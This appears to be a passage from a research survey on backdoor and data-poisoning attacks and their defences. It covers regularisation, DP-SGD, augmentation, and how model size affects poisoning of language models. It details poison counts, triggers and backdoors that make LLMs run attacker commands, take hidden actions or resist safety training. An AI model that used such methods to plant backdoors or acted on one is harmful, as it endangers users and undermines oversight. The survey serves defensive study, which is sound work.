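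Cinà and colleagues then compared clean accuracy with attack success at ten penalty strengths for the linear classifiers and fifty combinations of λ and γ for the RBF classifier. Some settings gave both high clean accuracy and low attack success. For the RBF classifier, these combined a strong penalty with a small γ, and the penalty mattered more. Cinà and colleagues describe the range of good settings as wide and the drop in clean accuracy as negligible, but they present the range in scatter plots and heat maps without stating its limits. Defenders therefore cannot take a recommended λ from the study, and such a value would be hard to transfer anyway, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the features and on how the loss is averaged.

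Larger or more visible triggers shrank the region, as in the twenty-point example, leaving fewer settings that stopped the attack. This is compatible with Flynn and colleagues' finding that a stronger training trigger can weaken an attack, because they kept the test trigger fixed, whereas Cinà and colleagues used the stronger trigger in both training and testing. An attacker who can use a conspicuous trigger at test time can overcome a penalty that would stop a small trigger, but someone is more likely to notice the conspicuous one.

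The size of the weights helps to explain these results. In linear classifiers, the norm of the weights grew as β rose, so learning the backdoor required larger weights, which a strong penalty discourages. The RBF classifier with a large γ and a weak penalty was already flexible enough to learn the backdoor without this growth. With a small γ, it behaved like a linear classifier and its norm had to grow. The one exception among the pairs was 5 versus 2 on MNIST, where the clean classifier was already quite complex and its norm did not increase.

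A linear classifier trained on poisoned digits had large weights in the lower right corner, where the trigger was. Cinà and colleagues also listed the seven training images that most influenced how a classifier labelled a randomly chosen test image. Many of the seven contained the trigger when the classifier was complex, but not when it was simpler.

### Two contradictions about λ

Parts of the paper seem to contradict the rest on whether a strong penalty helps. The captions for the lists of influential images describe an MNIST classifier with λ = 0.01 as highly complex and one with λ = 0.001 as less complex. For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the corresponding values are 0.1 and 0.00001. If a larger λ means a stronger penalty, these labels are the wrong way round. The journal version states that λ = 1/C, which confirms that a larger λ means a stronger penalty in the rest of the paper, but the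 captions still have the old values. The captions would make sense if the numbers were values of C.

The other contradiction is more serious. Both the journal version and the preprint say that, for linear classifiers, the region with high clean accuracy and low attack success consists of "low-regularized classifiers", meaning ones with a weak penalty. The learning curves and the slope formula show the opposite, and the journal version's remarks on model selection and its conclusion both recommend as strong a penalty as accuracy allows. The claim about low-regularized classifiers is probably a mistake, perhaps from the same confusion between λ and C.

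### Tests on neural networks

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on all ten Imagenette classes. They trained each for 10 or 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The results are in per cent.

| Poison rate | Network | Epochs | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | ResNet18 | 10 | 41.6 | 95.9 |
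| 5 | ResNet18 | 50 | 52.6 | 97.4 |
| 5 | ResNet50 | 10 | 72.0 | 97.8 |
| 5 | ResNet50 | 50 | 80.7 | 98.8 |
| 15 | ResNet18 | 10 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| 15 | ResNet18 | 50 | 88.9 | 97.2 |
| 15 | ResNet50 | 10 | 94.4 | 98.3 |
| 15 | ResNet50 | 50 | 95.1 | 98.9 |

The attack figures must be the share of triggered images to which the network assigned the attacker's chosen label, because they rise sharply with the poison rate and the original caption calls them backdoor effectiveness. The caption also describes them as the share classified correctly, which must be a mistake.

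At a poison rate of 5%, the attack worked on about two in five triggered images for the smallest and most briefly trained network, about half the rate for the largest and longest trained one. However, the smaller network's error on clean images was 4.1%, against 1.2% for the larger one. At a poison rate of 15%, the attack worked on at least 88% of triggered images in every run, so limiting size and training time made little difference.

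These runs varied the networks' size and training time but not the weight penalty. They show that simpler networks can be somewhat harder to backdoor, but the study's evidence for the penalty comes from the linear and RBF classifiers.

The slope was also less useful for networks. Influence functions are unstable in deep networks, so Cinà and colleagues estimated the slope by training at β = 0 and at a small positive β, then dividing the change in loss by the change in β. With β = 0.01, the rescaled slope of ResNet18 after 10 epochs was 0.9955 at both poison rates, although attack success was 41.6% at one rate and 88.0% at the other.

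This is partly because the arctangent squeezes all large slopes into a narrow range just below 1. Undoing it recovers some of the detail. For ResNet18 after 10 epochs at 5% poison, the loss on triggered images fell by about 1.4 when β went from 0 to 0.01, out of a total fall of about 6.5 at β = 1. For ResNet50 after 50 epochs, it fell by about 8 out of 10. Most of the larger network's fall in loss had therefore occurred by β = 0.01, when each poisoned image counted only a hundredth as much as a clean one.

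### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Cinà and colleagues advise defenders to make the penalty as strong as they can while keeping accuracy on clean data acceptable. This is easy to do, since most training code already has the setting. They cite Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who argue that well-regularised models are the only practical defence for deployed systems, because other defences require burdensome changes to the software that trains and maintains the models.

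The slope could speed up the search for a good λ. As Cinà, Grosse and colleagues pointed out in the preprint of *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2022), a defender can compute the slope without retraining the classifier on poisoned data for each setting. But the formula needs examples that contain the trigger. A defender who does not know the trigger would have to invent one, and a λ that stops the invented trigger might not stop a larger real one.

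Defenders commonly tune λ by setting aside part of the training data and picking the value that gives the best accuracy on it. If the attacker has poisoned 10% of the data, about 10% of the held-out examples will also contain the trigger and the wrong label. A backdoored model predicts these wrong labels and a clean model does not, so the backdoored model can score up to 10 percentage points higher. Tuning would then favour a penalty weak enough to let the backdoor in. Using a trusted set for tuning removes this advantage.

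In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues focused their analysis on choosing λ using a trusted set. They studied indiscriminate poisoning rather than backdoors, and argued that earlier work had undervalued regularisation. Their main example is a 2015 study by Xiao and colleagues, which found that linear classifiers remained very vulnerable to poisoning under several kinds of penalty. That study used the same λ however much poison the attacker added. A defender who tunes λ would probably choose a different value once the data were poisoned, so a fixed λ makes the attack look stronger than it is.

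They therefore model the attack as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation nested inside another:

- In the inner problem, training finds the weights that minimise the loss on the poisoned training set plus the penalty, for a given λ.
- In the outer problem, the defender chooses λ to minimise the trained model's loss on the trusted set, while the attacker chooses the poisoned examples to maximise the same loss.

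The attacker knows the training data, the model and the trusted set, but cannot alter the trusted set. Few real attackers know this much, so the assumption gives a worst case for the defender.

An exact solution is computationally intractable, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues approximate one. They train the model for a fixed number of steps, then work backwards through those steps to calculate how a small change in λ, or in any pixel of a poisoned image, would affect the final loss on the trusted set. They adjust λ to lower that loss and the pixels to raise it, then train again. The poisoned examples start as copies of real ones with flipped labels, and only their pixels change after that. On MNIST, the attacker optimises 350 images at a time, a total of 274,400 pixel values.

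### What the trusted set achieved

*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) contains the first full set of results covering both common types of penalty, L2 and L1. An L2 penalty, the type used in the examples so far, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values and tends to push many weights to exactly zero, so the model ignores those features.

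The tests used three two-class tasks: 0 versus 8 on MNIST, trousers versus pullovers on Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes versus frogs on CIFAR-10. Each had 5,000 training examples, of which the attacker replaced from 0 to 1,750 (35%). The trusted set had 500 examples for the first two tasks and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. All results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

For logistic regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared four choices of penalty. They plot the test errors without tabulating them, but the pattern was the same for L1 and L2:

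| Choice of penalty | Without poison | With heavy poison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Low error | Error rises sharply |
| Tuned once on clean data | Low error | Error rises sharply |
| Fixed at a very high value | Higher error, especially on CIFAR-10 | Error rises moderately |
| Tuned on the trusted set for each level of poison | Low error | Error rises moderately |

The very high value multiplied the L2 penalty by 1,000 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and by 10,000 on CIFAR-10. It multiplied the L1 penalty by 50, 25 and 100 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 respectively. The right strength varies with the type of penalty and the data, which is another reason not to copy a value from one task to another.

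As the attacker added more poison, the tuned penalty became stronger and then levelled off. An earlier workshop paper, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021), found a similar increase with L2 penalties on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and pictures of dogs and fish from ImageNet. It recommends that organisations training on untrusted data adjust their settings regularly, because a value chosen before an attack may be too weak during one.

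In their 2023 study, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues repeated the comparison on small neural networks with two hidden layers, but left out the penalty tuned on clean data. The networks had 25,393 parameters for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 198,785 for CIFAR-10. The penalty helped them even more than it helped logistic regression, which the researchers attribute to the networks' higher capacity, because an attacker has more freedom to change the decision boundary of a flexible model. They also tried a separate λ for each layer. The test error was about the same as with a single λ, but the penalties on the later layers rose faster than the one on the first, which suggests that the attack affected the later layers more.

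With a tuned penalty, a smaller trusted set gave lower test error than a larger one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but higher error on CIFAR-10. One reason a larger set can do worse is that the attacker in these tests also knew the trusted set. More trusted examples help the defender choose λ, but they also help the attacker design poison that does harm on new data.

### Why this may not carry over to backdoors

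Indiscriminate poisoning raises the loss on trusted examples, which makes the tuning procedure increase the penalty strength λ. A backdoor leaves answers on clean inputs almost unchanged, and the trusted set contains no triggers, so the loss on that set barely rises. The procedure could therefore choose roughly the same λ as on clean data, which was one of the two choices that failed against indiscriminate poisoning.

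In the twenty-point example with a = 1, the loss on the clean points is lowest at λ = 0, where the classifier fits all twenty points perfectly and gives the triggered input a total of exactly 1. A defender who minimises the loss on a trusted set made of the clean points would therefore choose no penalty and be left with a complete backdoor. Cinà and colleagues' rule does better. The classifier gets every clean point right at any λ, so a defender looking for the strongest penalty with acceptable accuracy would choose a λ well above the 2.6 needed to stop the attack.

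Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to backdoors, and they leave targeted attacks to future work. In their 2020 preprint, they also caution that data augmentation, another way to make training more stable, may work less well against targeted attacks and backdoors than against indiscriminate poisoning.

A trusted set is still useful for applying Cinà and colleagues' rule, because it gives a reliable measure of clean accuracy. But it cannot show whether the penalty has stopped a backdoor, so the defender has to decide how much accuracy to give up without knowing whether this helps.

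## Limiting the influence of each training example

A weight penalty limits the size of the weights, but not how much any one example contributes to them. An example that the model fits badly can change the weights a lot during training, and poisoned examples start out badly fitted. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) caps how much each example can contribute to a weight update and adds random noise. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) introduced the standard version to stop models from leaking private training records. A model that barely depends on any one record can neither leak much about that record nor learn much from it, so DP-SGD is also a candidate defence against poisoning.

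### One training step

Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. DP-SGD does the following at each step:

1. Draw a random batch of about L examples.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each example separately.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, and leave shorter ones alone. This is called clipping.
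4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add bell-shaped random noise with standard deviation σ × C to each weight's total.
5. Divide by L, multiply by the learning rate and move the weights against the result.

With C = 1, a batch of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, one example moves the weights by at most 0.1/256, or about 0.0004, per step. If 26 examples (about 10%) in the batch are poisoned, together they move the weights by at most about 0.01.

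Many training programs already clip gradients to keep training stable, but they usually do it after averaging, which gives little protection against poisoned examples. Suppose one poisoned example in a batch of 256 has a gradient of length 500, and the other 255 examples have gradients of length 0.5. The clean gradients add up to at most 127.5, so the average points mostly in the poisoned gradient's direction. Clipping the average shortens the step but doesn't change its direction. Clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length of 1 before averaging reduces the poisoned gradient to 1 and leaves the clean gradients unchanged, with a combined length of up to 127.5.

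DP-SGD limits complexity by preventing a few unusual examples from changing the model much, which restricts the functions that training can reach. The network keeps all its weights, so it could still represent a backdoor. Unlike Manoj and Blum's learner, a DP-SGD learner can leave a small group of examples unfitted, so the poison rate matters as well as the number of poisoned examples.

### Clipped gradients can still add up

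Clipping limits the length of a gradient but not its direction. Poisoned examples that share a trigger and a target label tend to push the weights in the same direction, and clean examples, which lack the trigger, may do little to counteract this.

Adding noise does not solve this problem. With the same settings and σ = 1, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of about 0.0004 per step. Because the noise partly cancels across steps, this grows to only about 0.004 over 100 steps. A poisoned example that appears once in those steps contributes at most 0.0004, so the noise hides it. But 26 poisoned examples in every batch, all pushing in the same direction, could contribute as much as 1.0, about 250 times the noise.

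### What the formal guarantee covers

Because DP-SGD is random, the same data can produce different models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing one training example can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its old value, plus δ. An outcome could be that the trained model classifies a particular stop sign with a sticky note on it as a speed limit sign. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is small, often 0.00001. The guarantee requires noise as well as clipping, because even one example's clipped gradient changes the model, which changes the gradients of all the other examples at later steps.

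*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) extended this guarantee to poisoning. Altering k examples is equivalent to altering one at a time, k times, so the factor becomes e^(kε) if δ is zero. With ε = 1 and k = 5, it is about 148. If a clean model would give the attacker's answer with a probability of 0.1%, five poisoned examples could raise this to at most 14.8%. With seven, the factor is about 1,097 and the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts the attacker. DP-SGD has a δ above zero, which raises the limit, but δ = 0.00001 adds less than 0.1 percentage points in the five-example case.

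A poison rate of 1% in a dataset of 50,000 means 500 poisoned examples, far more than this guarantee covers, though the defence may still work at that rate. Ma and colleagues attacked two other kinds of private learner and succeeded once they could alter enough examples, but their attacks did less damage than the theory allows. They suggest that differential privacy may protect better than the bound guarantees.

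*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a more precise calculation that tracks the whole trade-off between ε and δ instead of a single pair of values. It also covers the trigger. Ma and colleagues' bound compares a poisoned and a clean model on the same triggered input, which even the clean model may get wrong. The newer method also adds noise to the test input, so it can certify that a prediction would stay the same despite a limited number of added or removed training examples and a trigger of limited length. The defender has to train many models to estimate how often each answer occurs, and the guarantee can reduce accuracy. The experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

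### Tests on image classifiers

Du, Jia and Song tested DP-SGD on an MNIST backdoor in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (2019). They inverted four pixels in the bottom right corner of some training images and raised the label by one, with 9 becoming 0. Without a defence, attack success was 48%, 97% and 98% at poison rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5%. Clipping at C = 1 with no noise reduced attack success to below 0.4% at all three rates, while clean accuracy fell from about 99% to between 97.5% and 97.8%. Adding noise, with σ from 0.005 to 0.1, made almost no difference to either measure.

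This result is striking because, at a 5% poison rate, about ten examples in each batch of 200 were poisoned. The type of backdoor probably helped the defence, because the same trigger had to turn each digit into a different one, so the poisoned examples did not all push the model towards one label. A linear classifier could not learn this rule, for the same reason that Cinà and colleagues used a separate trigger for each class. Clipping may be less effective against a trigger that always leads to the same label, since that rule is simpler. Du and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

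They also used the clipped model to look for poisoned training images. Because the model had not learned the backdoor, it had a high loss on these images, and ranking all the training images by loss put most of the poisoned ones near the top. At a 5% poison rate, the area under the precision-recall curve for this ranking (where 100 is perfect) rose from 15 with ordinary training to 95 with clipping. However, DP-SGD is slow, and some of their training runs took up to 80 times as long per epoch.

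Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, studied why clipping might work against poisoning in general. They found that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be longer than those of clean ones and to point in different directions. They call any defence that reduces these differences gradient shaping, and they tested the idea with DP-SGD. In one experiment, they continued training a network already trained on Fashion-MNIST, adding 1% extra images that had a white square in the corner and the label "coat". The poisoned gradients stood out in the early epochs, but the difference faded as the network learned the trigger.

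Hong and colleagues did not measure whether DP-SGD stopped this backdoor. Their main tests used targeted poisoning with correctly labelled examples. With a single poisoned example, clipping helped considerably:

- On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, clipping at 0.1 reduced attack success against logistic regression from 46.6% to 9.3%. The model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy.
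- On Fashion-MNIST, clipping at 1.0 reduced attack success against a small neural network to 1.3%, for a loss of 4% of its accuracy.
- On CIFAR-10, clipping at 0.1 reduced attack success against a convolutional network from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. A run with a noise level of 0.4 had the same attack success and lost only 15%.

When the attacker could use several poisoned examples, clipping alone no longer prevented the attack. On Purchase-100, lowering the clipping limit from 8.0 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4, but the attack still succeeded on at least 94% of its targets. Hong and colleagues explain that several clipped gradients in one batch can add up to a large enough update. Heavy noise stopped most of these attacks, reducing success to 7% for logistic regression and 0% for a neural network, but the models lost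 75% and 61% of their accuracy.

### Tests on language models

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) provide the most direct evidence for language models in *Amulet*, which describes a software library for testing how defences against one risk affect others. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to classify the film reviews in SST-2, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The attacker inserted the token "cf" at a random place in some of the 67,349 training texts and gave those altered texts the same target label. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

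| Poisoned texts | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 | Clean accuracy, ε = 8 | Clean accuracy, ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 94.4 | 90.3 |
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| 673 | 100.0 | 54.7 | 50.2 | 94.1 | 89.5 |
| 3,367 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 98.6 | 93.8 | 88.1 |

DP-SGD almost completely blocked the attack at a poison rate of 0.1%, about halved its success at 1% and had almost no effect at 5%. A model trained on clean data without DP-SGD was 95.8% accurate. DP-SGD lowered this by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε = 1. ε = 8 was clearly the better choice for this attack, because the stronger privacy setting of ε = 1 reduced accuracy by about four to six points more but hardly reduced attack success any further.

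Waheed and colleagues attribute the pattern to Ma and colleagues' bound. The bound predicts that protection weakens as poison increases, but it cannot explain the amount of poison at which this happened. With ε = 1 and 67 poisoned texts, the factor is e^67, or about 10^29, so the bound would have allowed the attack to succeed every time. They also argue, more convincingly, that clipping and noise can suppress 67 texts because these are a small group of outliers, whereas 3,367 texts form a subpopulation whose gradients point in a shared direction.

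Du and colleagues' attack failed at a poison rate of 5%, while this one succeeded. The single target label may partly explain the difference, but the two experiments also differ in many other ways, including the model, the data and the amount of noise. Neither attack was designed to evade clipping. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) reports that clipping makes many poisoning attacks much weaker, but that attacks designed with clipping in mind work better.

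The modest loss of accuracy on film reviews may not carry over to harder tasks. Two studies of a different threat, in which a compromised model or its code leaks the user's fine-tuning data, measured the effect of DP-SGD on other tasks. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with DP-SGD cut its accuracy on mathematics by 67% to 91%, depending on the privacy setting. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) found that DP-SGD with ε = 4 removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning when the model depended on fine-tuning to learn the skill. A pretrained model probably needs only a small adjustment to recognise a positive review, so limiting each example's influence does less harm on that task. DP-SGD is also highly sensitive to settings such as the clipping limit, noise level,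 learning rate and batch size, according to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025).

### Strong data augmentation

Data augmentation randomly alters training examples to make them more varied. Mixup blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by area. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova et al., 2020) reports that CutMix greatly weakened a backdoor attack while raising validation accuracy by 9%. This is encouraging because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had doubts about augmentation as a defence against backdoors, but it does not show that CutMix would stop other triggers.

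Cinà and colleagues classify augmentation as a way to reduce model complexity. This fits mixup fairly well, because training on blends encourages the model's output to change gradually from one example to another. It fits CutMix less well, because CutMix probably works at least partly by disrupting the poisoned data, even though it does not try to identify which examples are poisoned. If CutMix pastes a quarter of a poisoned image, including the trigger, into a picture of a cat, the new label is three-quarters "cat" and one-quarter the attacker's class. If it pastes a rectangle over the trigger in a poisoned image, part of the attacker's label remains without the trigger. Both changes make the trigger a less reliable guide to the label.

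## Whether smaller models are harder to backdoor

The simplest way to limit a model's complexity is to give it fewer parameters. Several older experiments, including Cinà and colleagues' comparison of ResNet18 with ResNet50, suggest that this helps. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) tested models that learn which inputs belong together. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with five million sometimes did, and one with 30 million consistently did. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) studied federated learning, in which many participants jointly train one model. Smaller networks were also harder to backdoor in this setting, but they were worse at their main task.

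Comparisons between different network designs are less consistent. In a 2023 study of image triggers, Abad and colleagues found that VGG, which had the most neurons of the four designs they tested, was usually the easiest to backdoor. They suggest that a larger network can encode more patterns, even from a very small part of the data. However, in *BackdoorBench*, a version of VGG was especially vulnerable to the BadNets patch but generally less vulnerable than other networks to triggers that vary between inputs. Designs differ in many ways besides size, so language models that come in several sizes of the same design provide better evidence.

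A smaller model could be safer in three ways. It might need more poisoned examples, learn the backdoor more slowly from the same examples, or lose the backdoor sooner during later training on clean data. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, 250 poisoned documents might be enough to backdoor both a small and a large model, while only the large one keeps the backdoor after further training on clean data.

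### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so larger models trained on more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

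The harmless backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how hard text is to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

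Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. The table compares that assumption with the new result, using the average poisoned document length of 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
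| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data, so a larger training set does not dilute it. If the percentage mattered, backdooring the largest model would take over 20 times as many poisoned documents as backdooring the smallest. A larger training set also gives the attacker more places to plant documents and makes them harder for the defender to find, because the same 250 documents are hidden among far more clean ones.

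In most of these runs, larger models were also trained on more text. Larger models might learn a backdoor from fewer examples, but the extra clean text might have cancelled this out by weakening the poison. The runs with half and double the usual text help to separate the two effects. The 2-billion-parameter model with half the text was trained on about 20 billion tokens, and the 600-million-parameter model with double the text was trained on about 24 billion. The attack was about equally effective on both, so size probably made little difference in this range, at least for attacks that produce gibberish.

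Model size also had little effect on how quickly the models learned the backdoor. It started to work at a similar stage of training in all of them, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents. The timing was most similar in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor on Pythia-6.9B, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from a saved copy and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, attack success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

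### Fine-tuning and the learning rate

In fine-tuning, attack success also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. According to a formula they fitted to the results, 50% attack success requires about 17 poisoned examples with the least clean data and about 20 with the most. They caution that many other formulas would fit equally well.

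In experiments that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a much larger effect than dataset size. With 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A low learning rate therefore gives some protection, but an attacker who can add another 70 examples can overcome it.

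These fine-tuning tests did not compare different sizes of the same model. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, keeping the amount of data fixed. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were harmful. One kind of harmful example taught the models to answer dangerous questions and another taught them to be biased against Joe Biden, both without a trigger. The third kind planted a backdoor that made the models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

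Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for the dangerous questions (p = 0.001) and the political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129). Gemma 2, one of the eight model families, probably had the opposite trend on the first two datasets. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend was significant after every pass except the first, but leaving out a family after seeing its results makes this weak evidence. Bowen and colleagues describe their backdoor evidence as "inconclusive but suggestive".

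Other comparisons are also mixed. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested six model families and found that larger models were more vulnerable in Qwen-2.5 but less vulnerable in Yi-1.5. According to Bowen and colleagues, a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues tested models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. One attack worked much better on the two larger models, but another worked less well on the largest.

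More recent studies mostly find that smaller models are somewhat harder to poison than larger ones, or about equally hard. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), backdooring the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 took fewer poisoned examples than backdooring the 1.5-billion-parameter version. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning, also reports more success against larger models. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, and Gemma-3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters could all learn the backdoor.

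### More complicated backdoors need more examples

Producing gibberish after a fixed string is about as simple as a backdoor can be. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow set of behaviours, and they leave open whether more complex ones need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that Souly and colleagues' largest model was much smaller than the leading models, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex backdoor in a leading model.

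Later work suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed does depend on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to take a hidden action alongside the one the user requested. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 produced a reliable backdoor. Complicated triggers can also be harder to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested trigger rules at increasing levels of complexity, starting with a single token. At the ninth level, some runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples, and at the tenth, most failed.

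*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, trained them further on clean data, and then tested them. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never worked at any size.

Some of Hu and colleagues' runs also cast doubt on the idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the same type of trigger, the attack succeeded 20.8% of the time on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 40 billion tokens, and 0.8% of the time on the 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 100 billion. The additional clean text may have weakened the attack. But they ran each of these tests only once, and their repeated tests varied widely from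 run to run, so the difference could also be chance.

### Does a larger model keep its backdoor longer?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of whether backdoors persist, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them. According to Bowen and colleagues, the study found that safety training was less effective at removing backdoors from larger models. Souly and colleagues point out that these backdoors did not come from pretraining, so the finding may not apply to poisoned web text.

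They do not compare model sizes in their own results on persistence. In Pythia, more pretraining on clean text weakened the German-switching backdoor slowly. Training on examples of German questions answered in English was much more effective, reducing attack success almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced attack success to below 30%. However, these examples directly opposed the behaviour the attacker wanted, and a defender who does not know what the backdoor does may not have examples that oppose it.

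Hu and colleagues compare model sizes more directly. In their main experiment, all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then went through the same three stages of clean training. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt produced the attacker's command. With the more effective of two triggers, the final success rate was about 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest.

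Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining the backdoor through clean training. However, the rates were already about 14%, 56% and 92% after the first clean stage, and the two later stages hardly changed them. The smaller models may have lost more of the backdoor during the first stage, or they may have learned it less well to begin with. Testing before that stage cannot show which happened, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format in which the backdoor operates.

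### Why parameter count is a poor guide

A small model can have room for many exceptions to its usual behaviour, and an attacker needs only one. Suppose a spam filter gives each of 10,000 words a weight and adds up the weights of the words in an email. A backdoor that reacts to one word needs only one of those weights. Cutting the list to 1,000 words removes 90% of the parameters, but the backdoor still works if the trigger word remains on the list. Memorisation capacity is more relevant here than parameter count, because it measures how many exceptions a model can hold.

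Some theory supports using fewer parameters. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) studies linear and logistic regression on H honest and P poisoned examples. It proves that some leading defences, including a form of clipping, guarantee nothing once the model has at least 169 × H²/P² parameters. This threshold is 1.69 million parameters with one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, and 16.9 billion with one for every 10,000. The theorem covers poisoning in general rather than backdoors, and a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe. It also cannot explain Souly and colleagues' results, because the threshold rises as poison becomes rarer, and their attack worked on small models at tiny poison rates.

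How much data a study gives each model can also change what its comparison of model sizes means. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same data, while Souly and colleagues gave larger models more. Keeping the poison rate constant does not remove the effect of dataset size, because the number of poisoned examples then grows with the dataset. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) kept the poison rate at 1% while increasing an image training set from 500 to 50,000 pictures, and some attacks became stronger while others became weaker.

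### What a smaller model can be expected to do

Choosing a 600-million-parameter language model over a 13-billion-parameter one will not stop a simple backdoor. A complicated backdoor may require more poisoned examples in the smaller model, but this helps only if the attacker cannot add them. A smaller model may also be easier to clean by further training, but the evidence for this is weaker.

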